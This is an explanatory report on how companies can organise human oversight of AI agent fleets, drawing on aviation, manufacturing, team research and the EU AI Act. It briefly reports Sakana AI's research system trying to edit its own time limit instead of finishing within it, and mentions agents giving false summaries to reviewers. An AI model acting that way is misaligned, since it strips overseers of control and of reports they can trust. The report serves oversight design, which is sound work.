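Companies often treat human approval as a safeguard without knowing how well it works. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include it in the calculation of whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy. Their September 2026 paper, from the AI company Scale AI, gives the reliability of an agent and its reviewers together as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

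where c is the share of cases the company accepts without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people resolve correctly. A company can measure h or declare an assumption about it. If it measures h, Chatrath and colleagues advise using the low end of the estimate.

The researchers applied the method to 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' medical records. Each system stated its confidence in its answers, and cases below a threshold were marked for human review. The researchers set the thresholds using 375 cases and tested them on another 375, with a reliability target of 76 percent. No people reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed h was 90 percent.

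With Claude Opus 5, people would review 22 percent of cases. The system was right on 82 percent of the rest, so overall reliability was 0.776 × 0.82 + 0.224 × 0.90, or about 84 percent. The paper gives the lowest reviewer accuracy, h, at which each system would still meet the target after allowing for sampling error in the system's own results. This was 69 percent for Opus 5 and 89 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna, so GPT-5.6-Luna would have failed if reviewers were only slightly less accurate than the assumed 90 percent. GLM-5.2 would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because it sent them only 11 percent of cases and made too many mistakes on the others.

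Chatrath and colleagues also repeated the analysis with h at 80 percent. Across all the systems and a range of targets, the average share of cases sent to people rose from 53 to 76 percent. A company that overestimates its reviewers could therefore hire far too few of them.

The subscription company could estimate h before launch by giving its reviewers cases with known answers. These should come from the harder cases that its filter would send to people, and should include harmless ones, since h also counts a wrongful refusal as an error.

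### Recognizable tests, false expectations and surveillance

Reviewers may learn to spot the tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. Reviewers could likewise recognize a seeded refund if the customer's account has no history. The airport scores predicted covert test results despite this problem, so imperfect tests can still be useful. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) recommends a large library of representative threats. The company could also show reviewers a mixture of real and seeded failures and ask them which are seeded. If they do better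 than chance, it should rewrite the tests.

Seeding also makes failures seem more common than they are. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, adding seeded cases to 1 percent of the queue makes failures about 11 times as frequent. Reviewers may catch more failures when they see them more often, so the measured catch rate applies only while seeding continues. A company that tests its reviewers for one week a year can't assume that they do as well the rest of the year. Seeding may also lead reviewers to refuse more harmless requests, so the company should track those refusals and use the lowest rate of seeding that gives it enough data.

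Buser and colleagues note that feedback can also mislead screeners, who may wrongly conclude that a suspicious bag is safe when they learn that it contains no projected threat image. The company could avoid this by revealing seeded cases at the end of the shift, but reviewers would then learn from their mistakes more slowly.

The objection about surveillance is harder to answer, because a reviewer who expects punishment for each miss has a reason to refuse anything slightly odd. The catch rate will then improve even if the reviewer's judgment doesn't. Airport projection data can't reveal this, because the system counts rejected bags without separating false alarms from bags rightly rejected for something else, such as too much liquid. The moderators' accounts show that scoring can cause resentment and conflict, but not that it made people more cautious. If the company planted harmless but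 unusual requests alongside the failures, it could calculate d′ and see whether reviewers are judging better or just refusing more.

Keeping individual scores out of disciplinary decisions would also help. If account reviewers differ about as much as the airport's screeners did, a score reliable enough to affect someone's job would take at least 214 seeded cases, or about 134 shifts at the 1 percent rate. The company can use individual results for private feedback much sooner. Reviewers do need to expect some feedback, since Cymek's pairs outperformed one person only when they expected it.

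Managers also have an incentive to make the results look good. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the organization being tested usually controls the sample size, the categories and the standard for admitting an error. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the catch rate could choose easy test cases. Someone outside the review team should therefore choose the cases and set the pass mark before testing begins.

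## Who may pause, stop or overrule an agent

A company can give its reviewers stop authority, the recognized right to pause or halt an agent without asking permission, so that they can act on a failure as soon as they catch it. Suppose an account reviewer sees that an agent has misread the refund policy. If the reviewer has to find a supervisor first, the other 199 agents in a fleet that takes about 400 actions an hour may go on making the same mistake.

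### Four powers

"Stopping an agent" can mean four things, each with different consequences. Pausing holds the agent so that it can resume later. Stopping it permanently ends the run, and somebody else has to finish the work. Reversing undoes what the agent has already done. Changing its instructions or permissions affects every later case. If the subscription company gives all four powers only to supervisors, pausing will be too slow, but giving them all to every reviewer would let dozens of people rewrite the refund policy.

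| Power | Example | Who should hold it | Cost of a wrong use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | A refund looks odd | Any reviewer | One customer waits |
| Pause all 200 | Several agents make the same mistake | Any reviewer, who then calls the shift lead | Up to 200 customers wait |
| Stop for good | The price-plan agent has the wrong list of customers | The reviewer for a short case, the shift lead for a long run | Lost work and half-finished changes |
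| Reverse | Taking back wrongful refunds | The reviewer for one recent change, a specialist for many | A second mistake on top of the first |
| Tighten permissions | Requiring approval for every refund | The shift lead, at once | A flooded approval queue |
| Loosen permissions or rewrite instructions | Raising the refund limit from $100 to $500 | A named owner of the fleet, with a second person's agreement | All 200 agents repeat the error until somebody notices |

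These assignments are based on how much each action disrupts work and how easily it can be undone, not on any experiment. Everyone should be able to pause an agent because a pause causes little disruption and is easy to undo. Restarting should require more authority, so only the shift lead, or a specialist for harder cases, should be able to lift a pause, and they should record a reason. Otherwise a manager worried about the queue can cancel the reviewer's decision with one click.

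Reversing an agent's actions is often harder than it looks. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that some actions have none. A company can restore an old address, but it can't unsend an email that promised a customer a free year. A reversal can also cause new harm. If the company takes back 300 refunds and 20 of those customers were owed the money, it wrongs those 20.

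### How much suspicion justifies a pause

A pause is worthwhile when

p × L > D

where p is the chance that the agent is doing harm, L is the loss the pause would prevent, and D is the cost of the delay. At 40 cents a minute, a ten-minute pause costs $4. If the suspicious refund is for $200, the reviewer should pause the agent whenever the chance of harm is above 4/200, or 2 percent.

Pausing all 200 agents for ten minutes costs up to $800. If a shared fault turned one action in ten into a wrongful $50 refund and nobody else noticed for four hours, the loss would be $8,000. A reviewer should therefore pause the fleet if the chance of such a fault is above 10 percent and ten minutes is long enough to confirm it or rule it out.

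These thresholds are low, so most pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. If a reviewer pauses agents at a 2 percent chance of harm, 49 out of 50 pauses will be unnecessary, but each will still have been the right decision. A company that counts unnecessary pauses as mistakes encourages its reviewers to wait for much stronger evidence.

Stopping an agent permanently is more disruptive than pausing it, but a reviewer rarely has to do it on suspicion alone, because a pause gives them time to investigate. Pausing can be unsafe mainly when an agent is halfway through a change. The pause button should therefore hold such an agent at its next safe point, and a separate button should halt it immediately.

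### Why people don't use the authority they have

Airline first officers have the right to challenge a captain and the duty to take over if the captain can't fly. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the final approach. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer didn't take control. The NTSB later reviewed 37 major accidents involving US airline crews between 1978 and 1990. In 31 of them, somebody failed to monitor or challenge a colleague's error, and the captain was flying in more than 80 percent. Captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally, so this suggests people find it harder to correct a senior colleague, though captains may also have taken the more difficult flights.

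Fear of the consequences also keeps people quiet. In a 2012 study, Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at one European airline, who said they had spoken up in only about half of the situations that called for it. Their reasons included fear of punishment and damage to working relationships. At the subscription company, the drawbacks of a pause are easy to see, because the queue grows and a customer complains. The benefit is harder to see, because a reviewer who rightly stopped a wrongful refund may have no way to prove it.

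The authority to stop work does not help people who misread the situation. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had that authority in April 2010. When a pressure test on the well gave abnormal readings, they accepted a mistaken explanation for them and carried on. The well blew out hours later, killing 11 people. Similarly, a reviewer who believes an agent's false summary may see no reason to stop the agent.

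People may also defer to a machine that seems better at the job. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues had people assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The researchers expected participants to want some say over who did which task, but participants preferred to let the robot decide. This was a choice about scheduling, at which the robot was faster, and nobody had to stop it from doing harm. Still, reviewers whose agents are nearly always right could come to feel presumptuous overruling one.

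Airlines responded by training crews to speak up and captains to listen. Many also adopted a two-challenge rule, under which one pilot takes over if the other doesn't respond properly to two challenges. In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this kind of training and found that it generally improved crews' knowledge and behavior, but they couldn't establish that it prevented accidents. The company could use a similar rule for disputes between people. If a reviewer objected twice to restarting an agent, the agent would stay paused until someone outside the dispute had looked at the case.

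### Toyota's cord

Toyota gives assembly workers a cord to pull when they see a problem. Pulling it lights a signal and summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

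Workers can pull the cord on a weak suspicion because most pulls cause almost no disruption. The line stops automatically unless someone resolves the problem, so a defect doesn't get through just because the team leader is busy. An account reviewer's button could similarly hold the one doubtful action, alert a colleague, and pause the agent entirely if nobody cleared the action within a few minutes.

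The arrangement depends on staffing. Toyota's team leaders each look after only a handful of workers and stand a few steps away. If the company's shift lead is also covering a position with ten agents, calls for help will go unanswered and the default stop will become routine, and reviewers may then give up calling.

### Aircraft carriers and other high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s, a group at Berkeley began studying organizations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their dangerous work would suggest. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where a young and constantly changing crew launches and recovers jets on a small, crowded deck. Although the Navy has a strict hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking person on deck has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight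 operations without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they don't punish the sailor if it was wrong, and they often praise the sailor if it was right.

La Porte and Consolini later described how authority shifts with the pace of work. In quiet periods, people follow rank and procedure. When the pace rises, whoever has the relevant skill or the best view of the problem makes the decisions, and senior officers may take direction from juniors. In emergencies, the crew follows rehearsed roles. Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who worked with Roberts, argued that this works because people understand how their job fits with everyone else's. Weick and colleagues retell how a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found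 the tool, and the next day the seaman received a formal commendation.

At the subscription company, the reviewer who has followed the price-plan agent all day would likewise decide whether to pause it during a crisis, even if the shift lead disagrees. The shift lead would still control staffing and priorities. People can defer to the person who knows an agent best only if they know who that is, so the screen should show who has recently worked on each agent.

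Critics object that the Berkeley researchers chose these organizations for their success. Without a comparison group of carriers that had worse records, the studies can't show that shifting authority prevented accidents. Carriers also have constant training, plenty of staff and many people watching the same deck, and any of these could account for the record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US nuclear weapons system, which also appeared to have an excellent record, and found a history of near-accidents that the organizations involved had played down. An organization can look reliable from outside because it is lucky or hides its mistakes.

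The carrier studies are therefore better evidence that a strict hierarchy can still function with stop authority than that stop authority makes it safe. Their most useful detail is the promise not to punish an honest mistake, which directly addresses the fear that the airline crews reported and is easy to copy.

### What reviewers need besides a button

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires adequate knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because reviewers can't use a pause button well unless they can tell what the agent has done and when it needs pausing. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build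 than a usable account of the agent's work.

Supervisors can observe an agent's work well without reading all of it. In the fruit fly laboratory, one task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as standing or swinging. The lead researcher checked a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong before the labelling began. An account reviewer could use a similar plot of refunds paid against refunds that customers requested. Such checks can miss some errors. An agent that confused two programming languages' ways of counting could shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

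Control fails if the agent can change its own limits. When the Japanese company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, some experiments ran past the time allowed. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A pause button that only asks the agent to wait has the same weakness. A safer button cuts off the agent's access to customer accounts.

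Passi and Singh recommend that organizations name the people who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order it to redo work, inspect its logs or contest its output, and give those people time and training for the job. They base their framework on fieldwork and argument, and don't compare failures in organizations that meet the four conditions with failures in those that don't. But each condition matches a way authority failed in the older cases. The Deepwater Horizon crew lacked the knowledge to interpret their readings, and the first officers in the simulator intervened too late.

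### Blame without control

Reviewers who lack these conditions may still take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

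A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's operator had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, because she could have braked if she had been watching, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job in which people predictably stop paying attention.

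Reviewers at the subscription company check more carefully when the company records decisions under their names, but the same record makes it easy to blame them. If an agent's summary falsely states that a customer returned a product, the log will show that a particular reviewer approved the refund. The company should also record what the screen showed, how many cases were waiting, and whether the reviewer had the power to refuse. Investigators can then judge whether a careful person in the same position would have caught the error.

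### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires designs that let the people overseeing a system understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

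Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, has an extra rule that nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate checks fits the evidence that independent checks work better than joint ones. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are among the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

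The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The companies must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law lets them decide how to organize this, so it doesn't specify who should hold each of the four powers.

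None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until August 2, 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by late July.

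The company's account agents are probably not high-risk, since they mostly change addresses and issue refunds. An AI system that evaluated the reviewers' performance would be more likely to be high-risk, because the Act covers employment. Classification can be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 percent.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the oversight rules suit agents. They argue that a kill switch works only if somebody can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. This objection is stronger against automatic switches than against a person with a button, who can react to something nobody foresaw. But that person still has to recognize the problem, and Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act naively assumes that people can follow an agent's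 behaviour in real time.

They also read the two articles as leaving a gap, because developers must specify oversight measures but companies that use the system are not clearly required to carry them out. Article 26 does require companies to follow the instructions for use, and it refers to their freedom to organize resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider." That wording suggests lawmakers expected companies to implement the measures, but a court may eventually have to decide whether they must.

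General law may matter sooner to the subscription company. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that directors can't responsibly deploy an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They reason that further harm is foreseeable because agents in published cases have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, even if nobody can predict what a particular agent will do. Under negligence law, people should take available precautions against foreseeable harm. This is an argument from precedent, and Blycha and colleagues also promote their own system for revoking agents' authority. But they cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so the subscription company would be unwise to count on blaming an agent for a false promise.

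### Microsoft's position

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for Microsoft AI's models. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that it should guide model development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well its models will follow it.

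In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a different approach, which doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, he argues that companies should treat a model like an employee who has access to important systems and might make mistakes or be compromised (Nadella, 2026). They should therefore "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" and keep the controls on a model's access and actions outside the model. He warns that using one model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes." *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his seven rules include an emergency brake, so that an authorized person can always stop a model mid-task.

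Microsoft sells both AI models and the software that companies use to control access to their systems, so it benefits if customers accept this advice. The advice is still sound, because outside controls prevent failures like the Sakana system's attempt to extend its own time limit. Microsoft doesn't specify who the authorized person should be. If it is one manager per shift, a reviewer who notices a problem still has to find that manager first.

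### Whether easy stopping makes agents useless

Companies use agents because the agents can work without constant attention. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if people have to review every action, and Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using agents. If any one of dozens of reviewers can stop an agent over what they think is a 2 percent chance of a problem, the fleet might get little done.

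Unnecessary pauses take up little agent time. Suppose reviewers unnecessarily pause 2 percent of the company's 9,600 daily actions for ten minutes each. Those 192 pauses would take up 32 of the 4,800 hours that the 200 agents run each day, or less than 1 percent. If a person spends the full ten minutes investigating each pause, the company also needs 32 more hours of staff time a day, about 7 percent on top of the 480 it already spends on review. The greater burden is on staff, so the company should make pauses quick to resolve.

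The objection is stronger against pausing the whole fleet. One unnecessary ten-minute pause of all 200 agents loses about 33 agent-hours, slightly more than the 192 individual pauses put together. The objection is also stronger where agents depend on one another, because pausing one can leave others idle or working from old information. In these cases the company could let a reviewer pause only the affected type of action, such as refunds, while address changes continue.

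An organization could also record how often a pause uncovers a real problem. If almost none do, reviewers may need better information or a stricter threshold for pausing. If every pause is justified, they are probably waiting too long.

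## Self-managing teams compared with individual monitors

A self-managing team divides its own tasks, chooses its own methods and answers jointly for the result. An individual monitor judges cases alone, on a schedule someone else sets. The subscription company could have a shift lead assign every reviewer's work, or give five reviewers 50 agents and let them decide who watches which agents, who takes the hard cases and when to swap. Advocates of self-management expect it to make people happier, more productive and better at dealing with mistakes. Researchers have tested the first two claims fairly often but have rarely measured whether such teams catch more failures.

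### How coal miners organized themselves

In their 1951 study of British coal mining, Ken Bamforth and Trist concluded that the same machinery allowed more than one way of organizing people. Guest, Knox and Warhurst (2022) recount the study's history in *Humanizing work in the digital age*. In 1949, the National Coal Board had new machinery but disappointing output, and asked the Tavistock Institute to compare productive mines with unproductive ones. Bamforth, a former miner, went back to his old pit and found groups that had adapted the new machinery to their traditional way of working. These groups largely ran themselves and had high morale, little absence and high output. Elsewhere, longwall mining had broken such groups up. Bamforth and Trist watched and interviewed miners but did not run a controlled comparison.

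In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall coal faces in the same seam with the same cutting machinery. On one, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own main task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed a single team, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts as they chose.

| | Separate task groups | Self-managing team |
|---|---|---|
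| Working time spent outside the main production tasks | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20% | 8% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

About a quarter of all working time on that coal face went to problems that one group had created for another. The men who shovelled coal were paid by the ton, so they took little care to place roof supports where the next shift could easily remove them. The next shift had little reason to object, because the mine paid extra for the additional work. The subscription company could cause the same kind of problem by rewarding reviewers for the number of cases they close. A reviewer would then have a reason to approve the first half of a plan change and leave the rest, with poor notes, to the next shift.

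These results compare only one face of each kind, and the shared pay could explain much of the difference. The output figures also depend on the researchers' estimates of what each face could have produced. Trist and colleagues accept that the best conventional faces would outperform the worst self-managing ones.

Their second comparison avoids the problem of pay, because it looks at two self-managing teams that worked side by side under the same pay agreement. The men in one team mostly kept to one job and one place, while the men in the other rotated. The rotating team consistently extracted 2 to 3 percent more of the available coal. When the seam got worse and the work got heavier, one-day absences doubled in the first team and barely changed in the rotating team, which shared out the extra load but kept its most experienced men on the most critical jobs. The comparison covers only two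 teams, but it suggests that the freedom to move people around matters more than the label "self-managing."

Autonomous group working spread poorly. According to Guest and colleagues, managers and unions both opposed extending it through the British coal industry, and workers at an American mine narrowly voted against extending a successful trial. A 1970 follow-up of four Indian weaving mills that had adopted group working found it intact in one, weakened in two and gone from the fourth. Allsop and Wray report in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that British miners kept much of their autonomy until full automation brought surveillance systems that let managers see their work. A company may struggle to convince its reviewers that they manage themselves if it logs every click they make.

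### What Cherns's principles ask for

In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, set out nine principles for designing work, which Mumford summarizes in *Socio-Technical Design*. One of them, minimal critical specification, is to specify only what is essential. Under this principle, the subscription company would set the refund limit, require two people to decide on account closures, and say what share of harmful actions reviewers should catch. The team would decide who sits where and how to divide the queue.

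Another principle is to control deviations from the standard as close as possible to where they arise, so the group that meets a problem should solve it instead of passing it to a supervisor. For example, a reviewer who finds a wrongful refund would correct it and tell the others at once.

This principle needs care when agents share instructions, because a fault may come from a misleading sentence in the refund policy. If four groups of reviewers each correct their own agents, they will do the same work four times, possibly in four different ways. Reviewers should therefore correct individual cases and let the fleet's owner correct the shared instructions.

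Cherns also thought information should go first to the people who can act on it. Reviewers would then see their results on seeded test cases before their managers did. Team members should have more skills than an ordinary day requires, so they can cover for one another. Boundaries between groups shouldn't separate people who need to share knowledge, which is another reason for one group to supervise agents that pass work to each other.

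These principles are advice drawn from experience, and some are hard to follow in a company that runs day and night. Mumford reports from Swedish projects that self-managing groups separated by space or time had more trouble coordinating than groups organized bureaucratically. The self-managing groups needed excellent information systems. Five reviewers in one room can quickly agree on a change, but the next shift will know about it only if somebody writes it down.

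### Satisfaction and output

In one of the most careful field studies, Toby Wall and colleagues (1986) followed the introduction of self-managing groups at a British confectionery factory and compared them with conventionally managed workers. Satisfaction with the work itself rose substantially and stayed higher. Motivation, commitment to the company and work performance showed no clear change. The factory saved money because it needed fewer supervisors. Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Understanding Reactions to Job Redesign*, point out that the workers also received new training, so the gain in satisfaction may not have come from self-management alone.

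Office and service work is closer to reviewing agents. In 1994, Susan Cohen and Gerald Ledford compared self-managing teams at a telephone company with conventional teams that did the same kind of work. The self-managing teams reported a better working life and received higher performance ratings, though ratings can reflect what people expect of a new arrangement. *Developing Effective Self-Managing Work Teams in Service Organizations* (Cohen, Spreitzer and Ledford, 1996) describes 50 matched pairs of teams from this company. In the customer service offices that kept suitable records, self-managing teams did not have higher customer satisfaction or fewer complaints than conventional teams.

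Whether self-management helped depended on the type of work. Crews that installed and repaired telephones were jointly responsible for every customer in an area, and they performed better when they managed themselves. Service representatives in the small business offices each answered their own customers' calls. They shared tips and helped one another with unusual requests, but they had no real joint task, and self-management didn't improve their performance. A reviewer who approves one refund after another is much more like the service representatives than the repair crews. Calling five such reviewers a team will probably change little unless they share a task, such as keeping the total value of wrongful refunds low across their 50 agents.

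Cohen and colleagues also studied an insurance company that replaced its functional departments with regional self-managing teams. Over five years, productivity rose 40 percent, and the share of field agents who rated the service favourably rose from 55 to 73 percent. The company had no conventional teams left for comparison and had changed its whole structure at once, so these gains can't be credited to self-management alone. Among its 14 teams, those with happier members were no more productive and gave no better service. Teams with more varied work were more satisfied but less productive, perhaps because their members spent time learning and switching between tasks. The subscription company should therefore expect varied work to lower productivity, though it might accept this to preserve its reviewers' skills.

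In both companies, the most successful self-managing teams had good training, information and rewards, and some power over decisions. Morgeson and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They followed workers before and after a move to partly self-managing teams, and compared them with workers who stayed in ordinary groups. The move increased reported effort, use of skills and problem-solving, but mainly where the existing reward, feedback and information systems were poor, with no discernible difference where they were good.

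The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Self-managing teams and conventional groups both do better with good information. If an ordinary reviewer already gets prompt feedback and can see what colleagues have corrected, self-management may add little. The subscription company could therefore improve its screen and feedback first, since those changes are easier to undo than a reorganization.

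Broader research generally favours self-managing teams, but the benefits vary. Greg Stewart's 2006 meta-analysis of 93 studies found that teams with more autonomy tended to perform better, though how much better depended on the type of task. *Reengineering the Systems Development Process* (Janz, Wetherbe and colleagues, 1997), a study of software teams, suggests that autonomy may improve satisfaction and motivation more than results, which may depend more on how the team develops and learns.

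### Why better quality is not the same as better detection

In most field studies, the closest measure to error detection is quality. Banker, Field and colleagues (1996), in *Impact of work teams on manufacturing performance*, found that quality and labour productivity improved after an electromechanical assembly plant formed teams on its four production lines. All four lines adopted teams in the same month, so other improvements at the plant could account for some of the gain.

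Even if the teams caused all of the improvement, the result is weak evidence about reviewers. Assembly workers can raise quality by making fewer faults, but reviewers look for faults the agents made, so they can let fewer through only by catching more or by having somebody improve the agents. A study of assembly workers can't show whether self-management helps people notice somebody else's mistakes.

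Colleagues' mistakes are also harder for reviewers to see than they were for miners. A miner who arrived to find crooked supports knew that the last shift had done poor work, but a wrongful approval leaves no such trace. Shared responsibility gives people a reason to correct one another, but they can correct only what they notice. Reviewers will notice lateness, slow work and a long queue far more easily than a missed failure.

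### Pairs who divided robots between themselves

Experiments with robots come closer to supervising agents. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs. Most of the pairs were married couples and the rest were friends. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs used six robots to search buildings for bombs. The other half also had eight robots for clearing mines outdoors. Pairs shared all the robots, could message each other, and chose their own roles.

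On the mine task, a person working alone found an average of 28 of the 65 mines in 20 minutes, and a pair found 30.5, or 9 percent more. When bombs were the only target, one person found an average of 5 out of 12 and a pair found about 7. Many mines lay near the entrances to buildings, where people knew to look, and the rest were scattered, so the mine search became harder as it went on. Adding a second reviewer to the same 50 agents could have an effect as small as adding a second person to the mine search if the first reviewer already catches the obvious failures and the remaining ones are hard for anyone to find.

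In the task with mines, each member of a pair answered 42 percent more of a simulated commander's questions during the search than a person working alone, and reported 27 percent less time pressure. The researchers interpret this as spare capacity, which would be useful in a fleet whose problems come in bursts. To explore its value, they ran a computer simulation in which two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after losing 20 percent of their performance to communication. This result follows largely from the model's assumption that a robot does better when its operator returns before its performance has fallen to the minimum.

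Some pairs specialized, with one partner running the mine-clearing robots and the other running the robots that searched buildings for bombs. The more unequally the partners divided the mine-clearing robots, the more mines the pair found (correlation 0.89). How unequally they divided the bomb-searching robots had almost no correlation with the number of bombs found (−0.04).

The first correlation is strong, but it comes from only eight pairs, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.5. The measure is also ambiguous. Whetten and colleagues scored specialization as the difference between the numbers of robots the two partners controlled. A pair scores 6 if one partner runs six mine-clearing robots and the other runs none, but only 2 if one runs two and the other none, although the roles are just as separate. High-scoring pairs may therefore have found more mines simply because they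 kept more mine-clearing robots busy.

The experiment compares one person with two, so it can't show whether a pair that chooses its own roles does better than a pair whose supervisor assigns them.

### Pairs who shared all the robots

In the same year, Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, looked at how pairs organize themselves. Thirty pairs searched for disaster victims with 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. For half the pairs, the robots planned their own paths. The other pairs had to set the paths themselves. Nobody told the pairs how to divide the work. The researchers sorted them afterwards by what they had done:

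| | Split the robots | Mixed approach | Shared control of all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots planned their own paths | 3 pairs | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |
| People set the paths | 9 pairs | 3 pairs | 3 pairs |

The pairs who shared all the robots found more victims than the pairs who divided the robots between them, and marked the victims' positions more accurately. They also more often failed to mark a victim who passed through a robot's camera view.

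Automation had a large effect of its own, which explains part of these differences. Pairs whose robots planned their own paths found 15.9 victims on average, compared with 12.3 for the others, but missed about 70 sightings, compared with 43. Eight of the 11 sharing pairs had these robots, but only three of the 12 splitting pairs did. Even if strategy had no effect, this imbalance would have led the sharing pairs to find about 1.7 more victims and miss about 13 more sightings.

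Wang and colleagues also ran a two-way analysis of strategy and automation. Strategy was still related to the number of victims found per square metre explored (p = 0.042), and the sharing pairs did best. This suggests that two people with access to every camera may search an area more thoroughly. But the researchers tested every performance measure this way and report an effect of strategy only on this one, so it could be a chance result. The analysis doesn't establish that sharing led pairs to find more victims in total or to miss more sightings.

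The pairs also chose their own arrangements, which creates a problem that no such analysis can remove. Partners who communicate well may be more likely to share everything, and they might have done well under any arrangement. The pairs' choices are still informative. Most pairs divided the robots when they had to steer them and watched them together when the robots steered themselves. A review team might sensibly do the same by dividing up agents that need long corrections and sharing those that rarely need any.

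Sharing also caused confusion. Pairs who shared all the robots later deleted nearly half of the victim markers they had placed, compared with about 16 percent for people with their own robots. At the subscription company, two reviewers might similarly correct the same customer's account.

### Groups and AI advice

Discussion within a team may not protect against a persuasive but mistaken agent, even though one person can notice what another has overlooked. Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested a related case in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, in which individuals and groups used an AI model's recommendations to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in their decision than individuals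 were. They were also more willing to credit the AI for correct decisions.

Predicting reoffending differs from reviewing an agent's log because nobody can check the prediction on the spot. A reviewer who can show the others payment records might easily convince them that a summary is false. Still, the result fits Skitka's finding that flight crews followed a faulty aid as often as individuals did.

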